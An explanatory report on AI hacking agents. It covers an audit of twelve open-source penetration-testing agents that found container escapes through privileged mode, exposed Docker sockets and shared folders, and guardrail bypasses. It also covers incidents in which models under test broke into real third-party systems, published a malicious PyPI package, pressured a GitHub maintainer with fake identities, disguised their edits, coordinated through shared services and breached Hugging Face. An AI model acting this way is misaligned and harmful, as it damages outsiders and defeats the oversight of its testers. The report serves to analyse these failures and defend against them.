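AI Now also warns against agents whose output informs decisions about security or safety, as a reconnaissance report usually does. Isolation does not address this objection, because a hijacked agent can still leave a vulnerable server out of its report. The operator would need to check important findings another way, for example by running an ordinary scan without a model and comparing the results.

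## An audit of twelve open-source hacking agents

The planted file got an attacker's program running in the worker in nearly every trial. In a June 2026 audit, Pasquini and colleagues examined what such a program could do next in each of the twelve agents.

### Which agents, and with what settings

The researchers picked the most popular open-source agents advertised for testing systems from the outside, without the source code, and left out those that only review code. Of those chosen, STRIX had the most GitHub stars in June 2026 (25,951) and DarkMoon had the fewest (379).

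The auditors kept each agent's default settings, except that they switched on any optional sandbox or guardrail (a check meant to stop the agent from doing something forbidden). They also assumed that the operator had replaced any default passwords and reset the worker after every job, although few of the projects enforce or suggest this. Real installations may therefore be less secure than the audited ones. CAI, Artemis and PentestAgent, for example, all make the sandbox optional.

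The attacker in the audit controls only the machine that the agent is testing and starts with no knowledge of the operator or the agent. Many of the later steps relied on quirks of a particular product, so an attacker inside the worker would first have to work out which agent the worker belonged to. That is probably not hard, since the code of all twelve agents is public.

The paper says that none of the agents involves human approval, although its feature table lists approval as an option in RedAmon. An alert operator might have used that option to stop the planted file from running. Approval would not have helped once the file had run, because an operator approves only what the model proposes, and an attacker who controls the worker can act without the model.

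### What an attacker could reach

METATRON, nebula and xalgorix have no sandbox, so the attacker's program runs directly on the host from the start. These three are less popular, with about 6 per cent of the twelve agents' combined stars. The other nine run their tools in Docker containers.

The researchers could reach secrets in 11 of the 12 agents, all except STRIX. These included keys for the paid model and commercial hacking tools, and records of other jobs, which may contain clients' passwords and unfixed weaknesses. The worker needs none of these secrets. Many developers had put the orchestrator and the worker in the same container, so a program that takes over the worker can also read the orchestrator's keys.

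RedAmon uses separate containers, but both hold the same internal key, which its web application accepts instead of a login. A program in the worker could use that key to read every user's full conversations, including those from past jobs.

Resetting the worker deletes whatever an attacker has left inside it, but in ten of the twelve agents the attacker could keep control by changing the agent's code or settings, or by planting a program in the orchestrator or on the host. RedAmon's worker, for instance, could write to a folder on the host that held the source code of its MCP servers. A reset does not change that folder, so the new worker loads the altered code when it starts.

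In Artemis, the researchers found only a weaker method, which plants instructions in material the agent saves and rereads in later sessions, such as its memory. The attacker regains control only if the model rereads those instructions and follows them.

Pasquini and colleagues report that an attacker could gain some form of access to the host through ten of the twelve agents and run any command there through eight. Their summary table lists a ninth agent, PentestGPT, as giving full command execution, but there are good reasons to prefer the lower figure. The paper's list of escapes includes five complete ones and omits PentestGPT, and the three agents without a sandbox bring the total to eight. According to the summary table, an attacker who controls the host obtains all its secrets, but the table lists only the model keys for PentestGPT. PentestGPT's orchestrator also runs inside the container,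 so taking it over would not by itself give an attacker control of the host.

The remaining two agents, RedAmon and PentestGPT, allowed partial access to the host. In RedAmon, the researchers could start their own container on the host's network but could not run commands on the host itself. The paper does not describe the kind of host access PentestGPT allowed.

### How attackers got out of the containers

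Anthropic rates the isolation strength of Docker containers as "setup dependent", and the audit shows how much the setup matters. The escapes that Pasquini and colleagues describe used access that the agents' developers had granted, and none relied on a kernel flaw.

Privileged mode gives a container the broadest access. Docker normally withholds many of the administrator's capabilities from a container and filters its requests to the kernel, but privileged mode grants every capability and removes the filters. JetBrains' *Sysbox Configuration*, a help page for software that runs programmers' work environments, warns that a program in a privileged container has root access to the host. CAI ran a container in this mode, and the researchers found four ways to escape it, each requiring a single command.

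Some agents put the worker on the host's network. A container normally has its own network, so it cannot contact services that accept connections only from programs on the host. A worker on the host's network can contact them, and they may not require a password if the developer expected only local programs to connect. AIRecon's orchestrator runs on the host and accepted requests without a password. From the worker, the researchers sent the orchestrator a message asking the model to run code with a tool that works on the host instead of in the worker. The model ran the code because the message looked as if the operator had written it.

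The Docker socket is a file that programs use to send instructions to Docker's background service, which runs as root on the host. A containerized program that can use the socket can have Docker start a second container with full privileges and access to all the host's files. The restrictions on the first container don't apply to the second. The researchers escaped from DarkMoon and PentAGI this way. Docker warns that passing the host's socket into a container would give an agent "full access to your environment".

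Even people who build sandboxes for agents have overlooked this. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes how ai-jail, a program for confining AI agents, gave its sandbox read and write access to the socket. After a user reported the problem, the developer disabled that access by default in July 2026 but kept it as an option because some of their own projects need Docker.

Several agents shared folders unsafely between the worker and the orchestrator. The worker has to hand over files such as reports, and a shared folder is the easiest way to do it. But if that folder also holds code or settings that the host uses later, the worker can change what the host runs. PentestAgent shared its settings folder, so an attacker could add a malicious MCP server to the settings. The next time the operator started PentestAgent, it would launch the attacker's program on the host with her permissions and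 API keys.

CAI shared a folder that usually holds SSH credentials, and DarkMoon shared one that usually holds credentials for Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. An attacker might use such credentials to move from the host to other systems.

Two of the agents, CAI and RedAmon, also turned off protections around the kernel. Both disabled seccomp, which limits the requests a program can make to the kernel. RedAmon also disabled AppArmor, which restricts the files and other resources a program can use. This exposes more of the kernel and gives a program more chances to find a flaw, though it does not by itself open a way out of the container. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* notes that people have escaped from containers through kernel flaws.

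The table below lists the extra privileges Pasquini and colleagues recorded. CAP_NET_ADMIN lets a program change network settings, CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets it inspect and control other processes, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN lets it perform a wide range of administrative actions. A "host address" is a name the container can use to contact the host.

| Agent | Network privileges | Other privileges | Host access found |
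|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Host network, CAP_NET_RAW, CAP_NET_ADMIN | Privileged mode\*, Docker socket\* (development setup), SSH folder\*, seccomp off | Full |
| DarkMoon | Host network, CAP_NET_RAW, CAP_NET_ADMIN | Docker socket, Kubernetes folder | Full |
| AIRecon | Host network, CAP_NET_RAW, CAP_NET_ADMIN | Root without a password | Full |
| PentestAgent | CAP_NET_ADMIN | Privileged mode, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, settings folder | Full |
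| PentAGI | None listed | Docker socket\* | Full |
| RedAmon | CAP_NET_RAW, CAP_NET_ADMIN, host address\* | CAP_SYS_PTRACE, seccomp off, AppArmor off | Partial |
| PentestGPT | CAP_NET_ADMIN, virtual network device, host address | Root without a password | Unclear |
| STRIX | CAP_NET_RAW, CAP_NET_ADMIN, host address | None listed | None |

\* According to the paper, only the orchestrator's container had this privilege.

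The list has no row for Artemis and leaves out the folder of source code that RedAmon's worker could change. It also lists only PentAGI's orchestrator as having the Docker socket, whereas the paper's account of the escape puts the socket in the container where the agent works. That account is probably right, because an earlier talk about ten of the agents, Pasquini and Bazyli's *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, shows an attack on PentAGI in which a program that the agent downloads reaches the host through the socket.

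### Why developers granted so much

Port scanning explains much of this. Nmap needs raw sockets for many of its scans, and some other security tools work directly with memory and need other privileges. To make all these tools work in one container, a developer has to give it every privilege that any of them needs.

But scanning explains only some of the privileges in the table. For a container that runs nothing but port scanners, Pasquini and Bazyli list two capabilities, one for raw packets and one for using low-numbered ports. A port scan does not need the operator's SSH keys or control of Docker. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that developers often granted more than the tools required, sometimes choosing privileged mode for convenience. Granting too much is tempting because users complain when a missing capability makes a scan fail, while everything seems to work when a container has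 more than it needs.

PentAGI had a different reason for using the socket. Its main service needs the socket to manage containers, according to vxcontrol's *PentAGI*, the project's introduction to its code. The orchestrator does need this access because it starts the workers, but that doesn't require putting the socket inside a container where the model can run any command.

### Why none of the guardrails held

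Seven of the agents have guardrails. AIRecon, CAI, DarkMoon and xalgorix block certain commands, and DarkMoon and METATRON allow only listed programs. CAI also looks for prompt injection, and xalgorix decodes disguised text before checking it. Surprisingly for penetration-testing tools, only PentestAgent and RedAmon check whether an action is in scope.

The researchers got past all of these guardrails. The guardrails check only the command that the model proposes, before the worker runs it. Once an attacker's program is running in the worker, it can open network connections without any guardrail checking them.

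RedAmon has a list of about 150 sensitive domains, such as those of governments and banks, that the agent must not contact. It checks the target against the list when the operator sets up a job, and a second model reviews each tool call during the job. An attacker who has taken over the worker can bypass both checks by running a program that contacts a listed government website directly. The site's administrators would see an attack from the operator's address, while her screen would show an ordinary test. Pasquini and colleagues say she could reliably discover the attack only by reading the worker's raw logs, which users of these agents do not normally do.

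Some guardrails failed even when the attacker supplied no program. A guardrail might block a forbidden scan that the model requests directly but allow the same scan if the model saves it in a script and runs the script. The researchers also got past most lists of commands and domains by using another name for a command or changing its arguments. An agent that isn't under attack could bypass a guardrail by accident, since saving commands in a script is normal.

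A sandbox has a similar weakness if the model can decide when to use it. Pasquini and Bazyli describe an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run individual commands in a sandbox. The attacker's program detects the sandbox and displays a plausible but false error message that the sandbox has blocked a file the program needs. In response, the agent runs the program again outside the sandbox. Pasquini and Bazyli conclude that a model should never decide when to enforce a policy.

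Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, who have no stated connection with the audit, also consider existing guardrails unsuitable for hacking agents. Developers designed these guardrails for chatbots, assuming that a person is supervising, the input is trustworthy and the output is only text. An agent that turns a hostile server's replies into commands breaks all three assumptions. Their paper is a literature survey, so it supports the explanation but does not add a second test.

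Guardrails at this level can still catch mistakes, such as a model misreading an address and proposing to scan the wrong company. But they cannot contain a hijacked worker, so Pasquini and colleagues want the limits on network traffic enforced outside the worker.

### What STRIX did differently

STRIX was the only agent in which the researchers found no route to secrets, lasting control or the host. They could still run their own program in its worker and use it to attack other systems, so STRIX protected its operator much better than it protected third parties.

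STRIX's worker had both CAP_NET_RAW and CAP_NET_ADMIN, as AIRecon's did. But AIRecon also put its worker on the host's network, where an orchestrator accepted requests from anyone, and that combination let the researchers escape. The comparison suggests that developers can give a worker what it needs for port scanning without exposing the host, although one agent is weak evidence. Unlike most of the other agents, STRIX also keeps no memory between sessions, which leaves an attacker fewer places to plant instructions for later.

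STRIX and Artemis, the two agents whose hosts the researchers could not reach, have no guardrails. The researchers gained at least partial access to the host through all seven agents that do have them. Guardrails surely did not cause this, and twelve agents are too few to show a pattern, but a user who chose an agent by its list of safety features could easily have picked one of the worst isolated.

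The researchers did find one weakness in STRIX. It marks tool results with its own text labels instead of the separate format that model providers offer. A program in the worker can imitate the label that ends a result, and the model treats whatever follows as a message from the user. This makes the model easier for an attacker to steer, but it does not let the attacker run commands in the orchestrator.

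### PentAGI's promises and its settings

PentAGI is the second most popular of the twelve agents, with 17,668 stars. vxcontrol's introduction says all operations run in a sandbox with "complete isolation". PentAGI's documentation of its security tools describes isolated networks, limits on processor and memory use, and minimal Linux capabilities (CAP_NET_RAW and, optionally, CAP_NET_ADMIN). It does not mention the Docker socket.

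The description of the capabilities may well be accurate, but it offers little reassurance when the Docker socket is in the container. A program there does not need more capabilities, because it can use the socket to start a new container that has all of them. Pasquini and colleagues found that the example settings file turns this access on, so everyone who follows the standard instructions gets it by default.

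The developers evidently understood the danger. In their introduction, they warn that adding a user to the group that can control Docker gives that user the equivalent of root, and they advise operators to add only people they trust. But the default settings gave the same power to a model-controlled container that handles files from hostile machines.

PentAGI's *Distributed setup* explains how to run the workers more safely on a second server, so that an attacker who escapes from a worker reaches that server and not the main system. The developers strongly recommend this for production use, but the guide calls it an advanced setup and directs ordinary users to the standard installer. The audit covered only the default installation.

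*CVE-2026-14784* (2026), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, reports a sandbox flaw in the part of PentAGI that controls Docker, in versions up to 2.1.0. The entry dates from 6 July 2026, and as of mid-July the project had not yet accepted a proposed fix. The entry does not mention the audit or explain the flaw, so it is unclear whether the flaw involves the socket.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14784* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives this flaw severity scores of 5.3 and 6.3, both in the medium range. If the flaw is the exposed socket, these scores are too low. They are based on minor damage to PentAGI and none to other systems, but the socket gives an attacker control of the whole host.

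### How far to trust the audit

All the researchers work for Cracken, which sells an AI platform for testing organisations' defences. They audited free alternatives and did not include their own product, so they had a commercial interest in finding problems. However, they name the exact version of each agent and describe how most of the escapes worked, and many of their findings follow from settings anyone can read in the public code. Their claim about PentestGPT's host is the hardest to check because they give no explanation for it.

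The good results for STRIX and Artemis are less certain than the bad results for the others. One working escape proves a container is unsafe, but a failure to find one may only mean the researchers did not look in the right place. The paper does not report how much time they spent on each agent.

The audit also does not show how often such attacks happen. The researchers attacked their own installations and report no case in which a real attacker took over an operator's machine this way. The results also may not apply to commercial agents, whose code the researchers did not examine.

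Each result applies to a single version, and open-source projects can change their settings within days. The paper does not say whether the researchers warned the developers before publishing or whether any replied. Apart from the proposed fix to PentAGI, which may be unrelated, the developers do not appear to have responded in public. An operator using one of these agents today would need to check the current settings, starting with whether the worker has access to the Docker socket, runs in privileged mode or can write to a folder on the host.

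## Agents that reached real systems outside their task

An agent can attack a third party's systems without anyone directing it to. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, all reported that agents had done this during security tests. The agents were trying to finish the tasks their testers had set, and they had internet access, in some tests by mistake and in others on purpose.

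The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret information, the flag, on a machine and the agent has to break in and find it. Developers use them to measure what an attacker could do with a model. To measure this accurately, testers usually switch off the classifiers, separate filters that block hacking in the public versions of the models.

### An internet connection left open by mistake

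In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Across six of them, the models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

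The search missed some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This review found nothing else as serious.

Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, built all four exercises. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The prompts did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

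Nobody noticed the break-ins during the runs, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic had been checking only a sample of transcripts from such tests, and only afterwards. When it contacted the organisations in late July, the two it could reach had not detected the break-ins either.

### A fictional company with a real domain name

One of Irregular's exercises tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's database. The engineers invented the company's name. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that they normally check such names against real companies and websites, but that the check missed a little-known domain matching this one. The instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the test network, and the models stayed within that network in the vast majority of runs.

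In the one of four runs that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real company's website. The model noted in its written reasoning that the website and its users were real, then downloaded the users' email addresses, read their chat histories and deleted an account. Anthropic considers this incident the most harmful of the three it disclosed in July.

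The same name misled OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) says that a model mistook a real website for part of the exercise, exploited a basic weakness in it, and used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular found no damage beyond that site's own data. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Meta's models also reached the internet during Irregular's tests and attacked outside networks. Opus 4.7 came across user accounts on the real company's system that other AI agents had probably left behind.

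Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, so a tester who watched only the start of a few runs would probably have missed them.

Irregular also says that the issue came from a single exercise. That fits the domain name case but not Anthropic's other three cases, which happened in different exercises and did not involve a shared name.

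### A malicious package that strangers installed

Claude Mythos 5 also had to break into a fictional company. Early in the run, it found credentials inside the exercise that gave it access to the real internet. It also found a document indicating that people at the company would install a certain Python package. No package by that name existed on PyPI, the public registry where most Python software is published. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this route.

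The registry was the real PyPI, and the model spent most of the run trying to open an account there. It needed an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. To pay for a phone number, it tried credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which install new packages in sandboxes to check for malware. One of these sandboxes exposed its access credentials to the package, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. Like most developers of the twelve audited hacking agents, the company had left valuable keys in an environment built to run untrusted code.

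Before publishing, the model considered whether the registry was real and wrote that uploading to the real one would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed the year 2026, which was the correct year.

### Agents that lost their targets

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through an exercise because the environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The agent could reach the internet by sending traffic through the exercise's target machines. It tested whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica.

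The agent then scanned about 9,000 other targets while looking for its own. A human tester whose target vanished would probably have called the client first. The agent assumed the live machines near its old target were other contestants' exercises, broke into one, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Later it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

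In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The agent realised this and issued the command to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. The agent tried seven more times to give up.

Unable to stop, the agent found the same way out to the internet as the research model and entered a stranger's machine. There it found a password in a file, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the agent used up its text allowance.

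Anthropic later replayed part of the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end an impossible task without penalty. The model gave up every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The replays are only a rough guide to what would have happened, because another model may have made up the network's replies. Still, a working stop command takes little effort to provide, and an agent that scans unreliable machines will sometimes need one.

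### Internet access allowed on purpose

AISI connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. But between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

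Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these cases. In the most serious one, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

As part of the same effort, an agent that nobody had hijacked sent malicious files to real people and planted prompt injections where other people's AI tools might read them. One agent also left messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left there.

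The other two actions came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agent used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible, and it opened accounts with outside network services. It also tried to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for software in the exercise. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

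AISI has found no harm to anyone from these actions, though it says some had limited real-world effects. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

AISI's security staff discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. The staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The activity might well have continued for longer if the agent had not used Tor.

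### Which incidents a destination filter would have stopped

An egress gateway that allowed traffic only to listed addresses would have stopped all four of Anthropic's incidents if it had surrounded the whole exercise. A filter around just the agent's own machine would have done much less, as the table shows.

| Incident | Route to the internet | Filter around the agent's machine | Filter around the whole exercise |
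|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Direct connection from the agent's container | Stops it | Stops it |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Credentials found in the exercise | Unclear | Stops it |
| Research model and its neighbours | Through the target machines | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Same as the research model | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| AISI's runs | Open on purpose | Depends on the list | Depends on the list |

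The research model sent its traffic to a target it had permission to contact, and the target forwarded it. A filter next to the agent would have received only permitted packets. In a real penetration test, the client owns the target network and the operator usually can't filter what leaves it, so an agent that takes over a client's machine can attack outsiders from there. An agent that can only run port scans normally has no such route, because it never gains control of the machines it finds.

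The list also has to contain the right addresses. If Irregular had permitted the fictional company by name and that name had led to the real website, the filter would have let Opus 4.7 reach it.

AISI's case is harder because its agents needed some internet access to fetch tools. A short list of permitted sites would have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service. But many security tools are on GitHub, and a filter that lets agents download from GitHub also lets them create fake accounts and submit malicious code changes there, unless the filter inspects what they send. AISI could have avoided the problem by installing the tools in advance and leaving the connection off, though the setup would have been somewhat less realistic.

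An address filter that permits a website does not stop an agent from submitting forms there, as with the public comment in PortSwigger's example. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article based on Bloomberg reporting, describes a later Anthropic report on less serious incidents. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder through a form on a police website, claiming to remember someone who matched the description. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's site.

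### Was the configuration or the model at fault?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways its developers do not intend. Irregular argued that the attacks on the real domain revealed nothing notable about any model, because the site's security was so poor that most leading models could have broken in.

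Irregular's argument shows that the models were able to attack the site, but not whether they should have recognised that they had left the exercise.

There is a good case for blaming the configuration, because the prompts gave the models false information about their environment. Realistic details are normal in these exercises, so a convincing website does not prove a model has left the simulation. Two of the agents had targets that no longer worked. Anthropic still believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

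But Anthropic largely withdrew the July judgement in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and were reckless in pursuing the task.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing fresh copies of the model individual results from the original run, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said it was dealing with a real system in about 1 per cent of its actions. It could recognise the real internet but rarely did so during the task.

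The researchers also replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. Its behaviour barely changed, and it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays, so a false belief about the environment cannot fully explain what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

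Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated the reachable site and matching name as evidence that it had permission. In replays, it acted against the site about 69 per cent of the time. This fell to 23 per cent, mostly just reading, when a notice on the site forbade access, and to zero when the operator directly forbade it. A clearly written scope might have been enough to prevent this model from acting against the site.

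The research model stopped on its own, which Anthropic presented in July as an encouraging sign. However, the model may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of cases.

AISI's figures also suggest that how often agents overstep depends on the model. The 17 actions by Mythos 5 must have come from nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44, though all of them had internet access. The comparison is imperfect because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, and AISI misconfigured some of the prompts, which could make an agent think the exercise had no solution within its scope. But AISI found that agents overstepped in some runs even when they had the instructions they needed.

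In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates probably overstate the danger, since the simulation software is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models that misbehaved also correctly described their setting as a simulation.

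Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour. However, it had removed some training exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure on impossible tasks, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls removing them a mistake.

Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators suspected the companies of staging a publicity stunt to show off their models. AISI's account makes this hard to believe, at least for the GitHub incident, because AISI does not sell models and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

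The configuration and the model were both at fault, and correcting either might have prevented much of the damage. An operator has far more control over the configuration, since she cannot retrain the model. Before starting the agent, she can test whether the sandbox has internet access.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. It has since resumed them under rules that it also asks outside testers to follow, set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests now run without internet access by default. The only connection out of the sandbox goes to the model, and the keys for that connection are kept outside the sandbox. Testers must check this configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved.

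The prompt must include instructions on what is in and out of scope. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies when someone has misconfigured the network, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" can turn out to be false, as it did in Irregular's tests.

However, an instruction can become less effective during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when Anthropic reminded it of its scope immediately before a harmful action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Stating the scope once at the start of an hours-long scan may therefore do little to restrain such a model.

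Anthropic has also added live monitoring that blocks an action if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions, along with finer controls on network access. Its testers will have to justify each decision to allow that access. Irregular now recommends checking before every run whether fictional names match real domains, because someone may register a matching domain at any time.

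Irregular warns that these tests are difficult to monitor because nearly everything an agent does in a hacking exercise looks like an attack. A monitor therefore needs to be given the scope of the exercise. It may also work better without seeing the agent's reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

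Most of the published analysis of Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic. The company has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and staff for an investigation. METR published a report on Anthropic's research in November 2026, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report was separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents.

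## The Hugging Face breach and how strong a sandbox must be

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a network with no direct internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. They got out through a service that OpenAI let them use for downloading software. In the incidents at AISI, by contrast, the testers had left internet access on.

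On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and reasoning, but the agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation. Most of what is known about the sandbox therefore comes from OpenAI, which built it.

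### A package service with a way out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They ran in containers and sometimes needed to install software packages. To keep the containers away from the public registries, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches and stores packages. The containers could contact Artifactory, which could contact the internet.

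This arrangement had started to fail two months earlier. In May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed around then. A month later, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory.

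On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported a port scan inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity brought Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service, removed the containers' shared login and blocked the flawed functions. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

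Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

On 9 July, two agents gained root access to the virtual machine hosting their containers. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly to the internet. The agent then got out through Artifactory, a route that the filter on direct connections did not block.

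### What the agents wanted and what they reached

According to METR, about 1,200 agents used Artifactory as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could write to Artifactory with only the permissions needed to install packages.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI says 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they expected an automatic grader to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI says they attacked Hugging Face to find solutions, but METR thinks they did it mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents expected, so they probably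 gained nothing by trying to get round it.

The agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, along with flaws in the site's own systems. They ran code in 41 instances of the program that processes users' datasets, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code there, they had administrator access to several groups of machines. They also broke into another company's application on the cloud service Modal and used it to relay their traffic.

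Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping what it could do. That fairly describes reconnaissance, but the intrusion was still harmful.

Agents also breached OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, reading 956 secrets from an internal store. A little over an hour later, agents escaped from an Artifactory container to its host machine through a published Linux kernel flaw. None of the escapes in the audit of twelve hacking agents needed a kernel flaw, but this escape shows that agents can exploit one outside a laboratory.

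Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI stopped the tests after an alert on 19 July and linked them to the intrusion the next day. It then blocked all outgoing traffic from the containers, required each workload to run inside a small virtual machine and removed Artifactory from that environment.

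OpenAI has since added monitors that read the models' reasoning, and says they would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI developed them after it knew what to look for.

### Every permitted service is part of the boundary

The breach shows why operators need to treat the package service as part of the sandbox. If a worker can contact a service, and the service can contact the internet, a flaw in the service may give the worker internet access too. An egress gateway that permits the service's address will pass all of this traffic.

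A scanning worker may need several such services, perhaps one for looking up domain names, one for updates and one for storing results. Each needs as much attention as the container:

- It should have only the connections its job requires. A package service that has been filled in advance needs no internet connection while the scan runs.
- Each job should have its own copy of the service, or at least its own storage. OpenAI removed the shared login in July, but agents could still exchange messages because they used the same Artifactory.
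- The operator should install security updates for the service and record its outgoing traffic from somewhere the worker cannot reach.
- An alert about the service should be enough to stop the run.

Limiting Artifactory to a few public registries would have helped, but those registries also accept uploads. OpenAI's agents used someone else's account on a public storage service to store credentials and attack material. Most scans don't need the package service if their tools are preinstalled.

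### Three kinds of isolation

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, gives a useful way to describe such failures. Inspect is AISI's open-source framework for testing models. The toolkit comes with a protocol that divides isolation into three kinds. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the machine that runs the sandbox or damaging that machine. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can contact.

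A sandbox can be strong in one of these and weak in another. AISI's own agents ran in virtual machines in July 2026, which gave them good host isolation, but they had open internet access. nmap-mcp-server was meant to provide tooling isolation by offering only a port scan, but a flaw let callers run anything. OpenAI's sandbox had a network barrier with a hole in it, and the agents could find the hole because they could run arbitrary commands.

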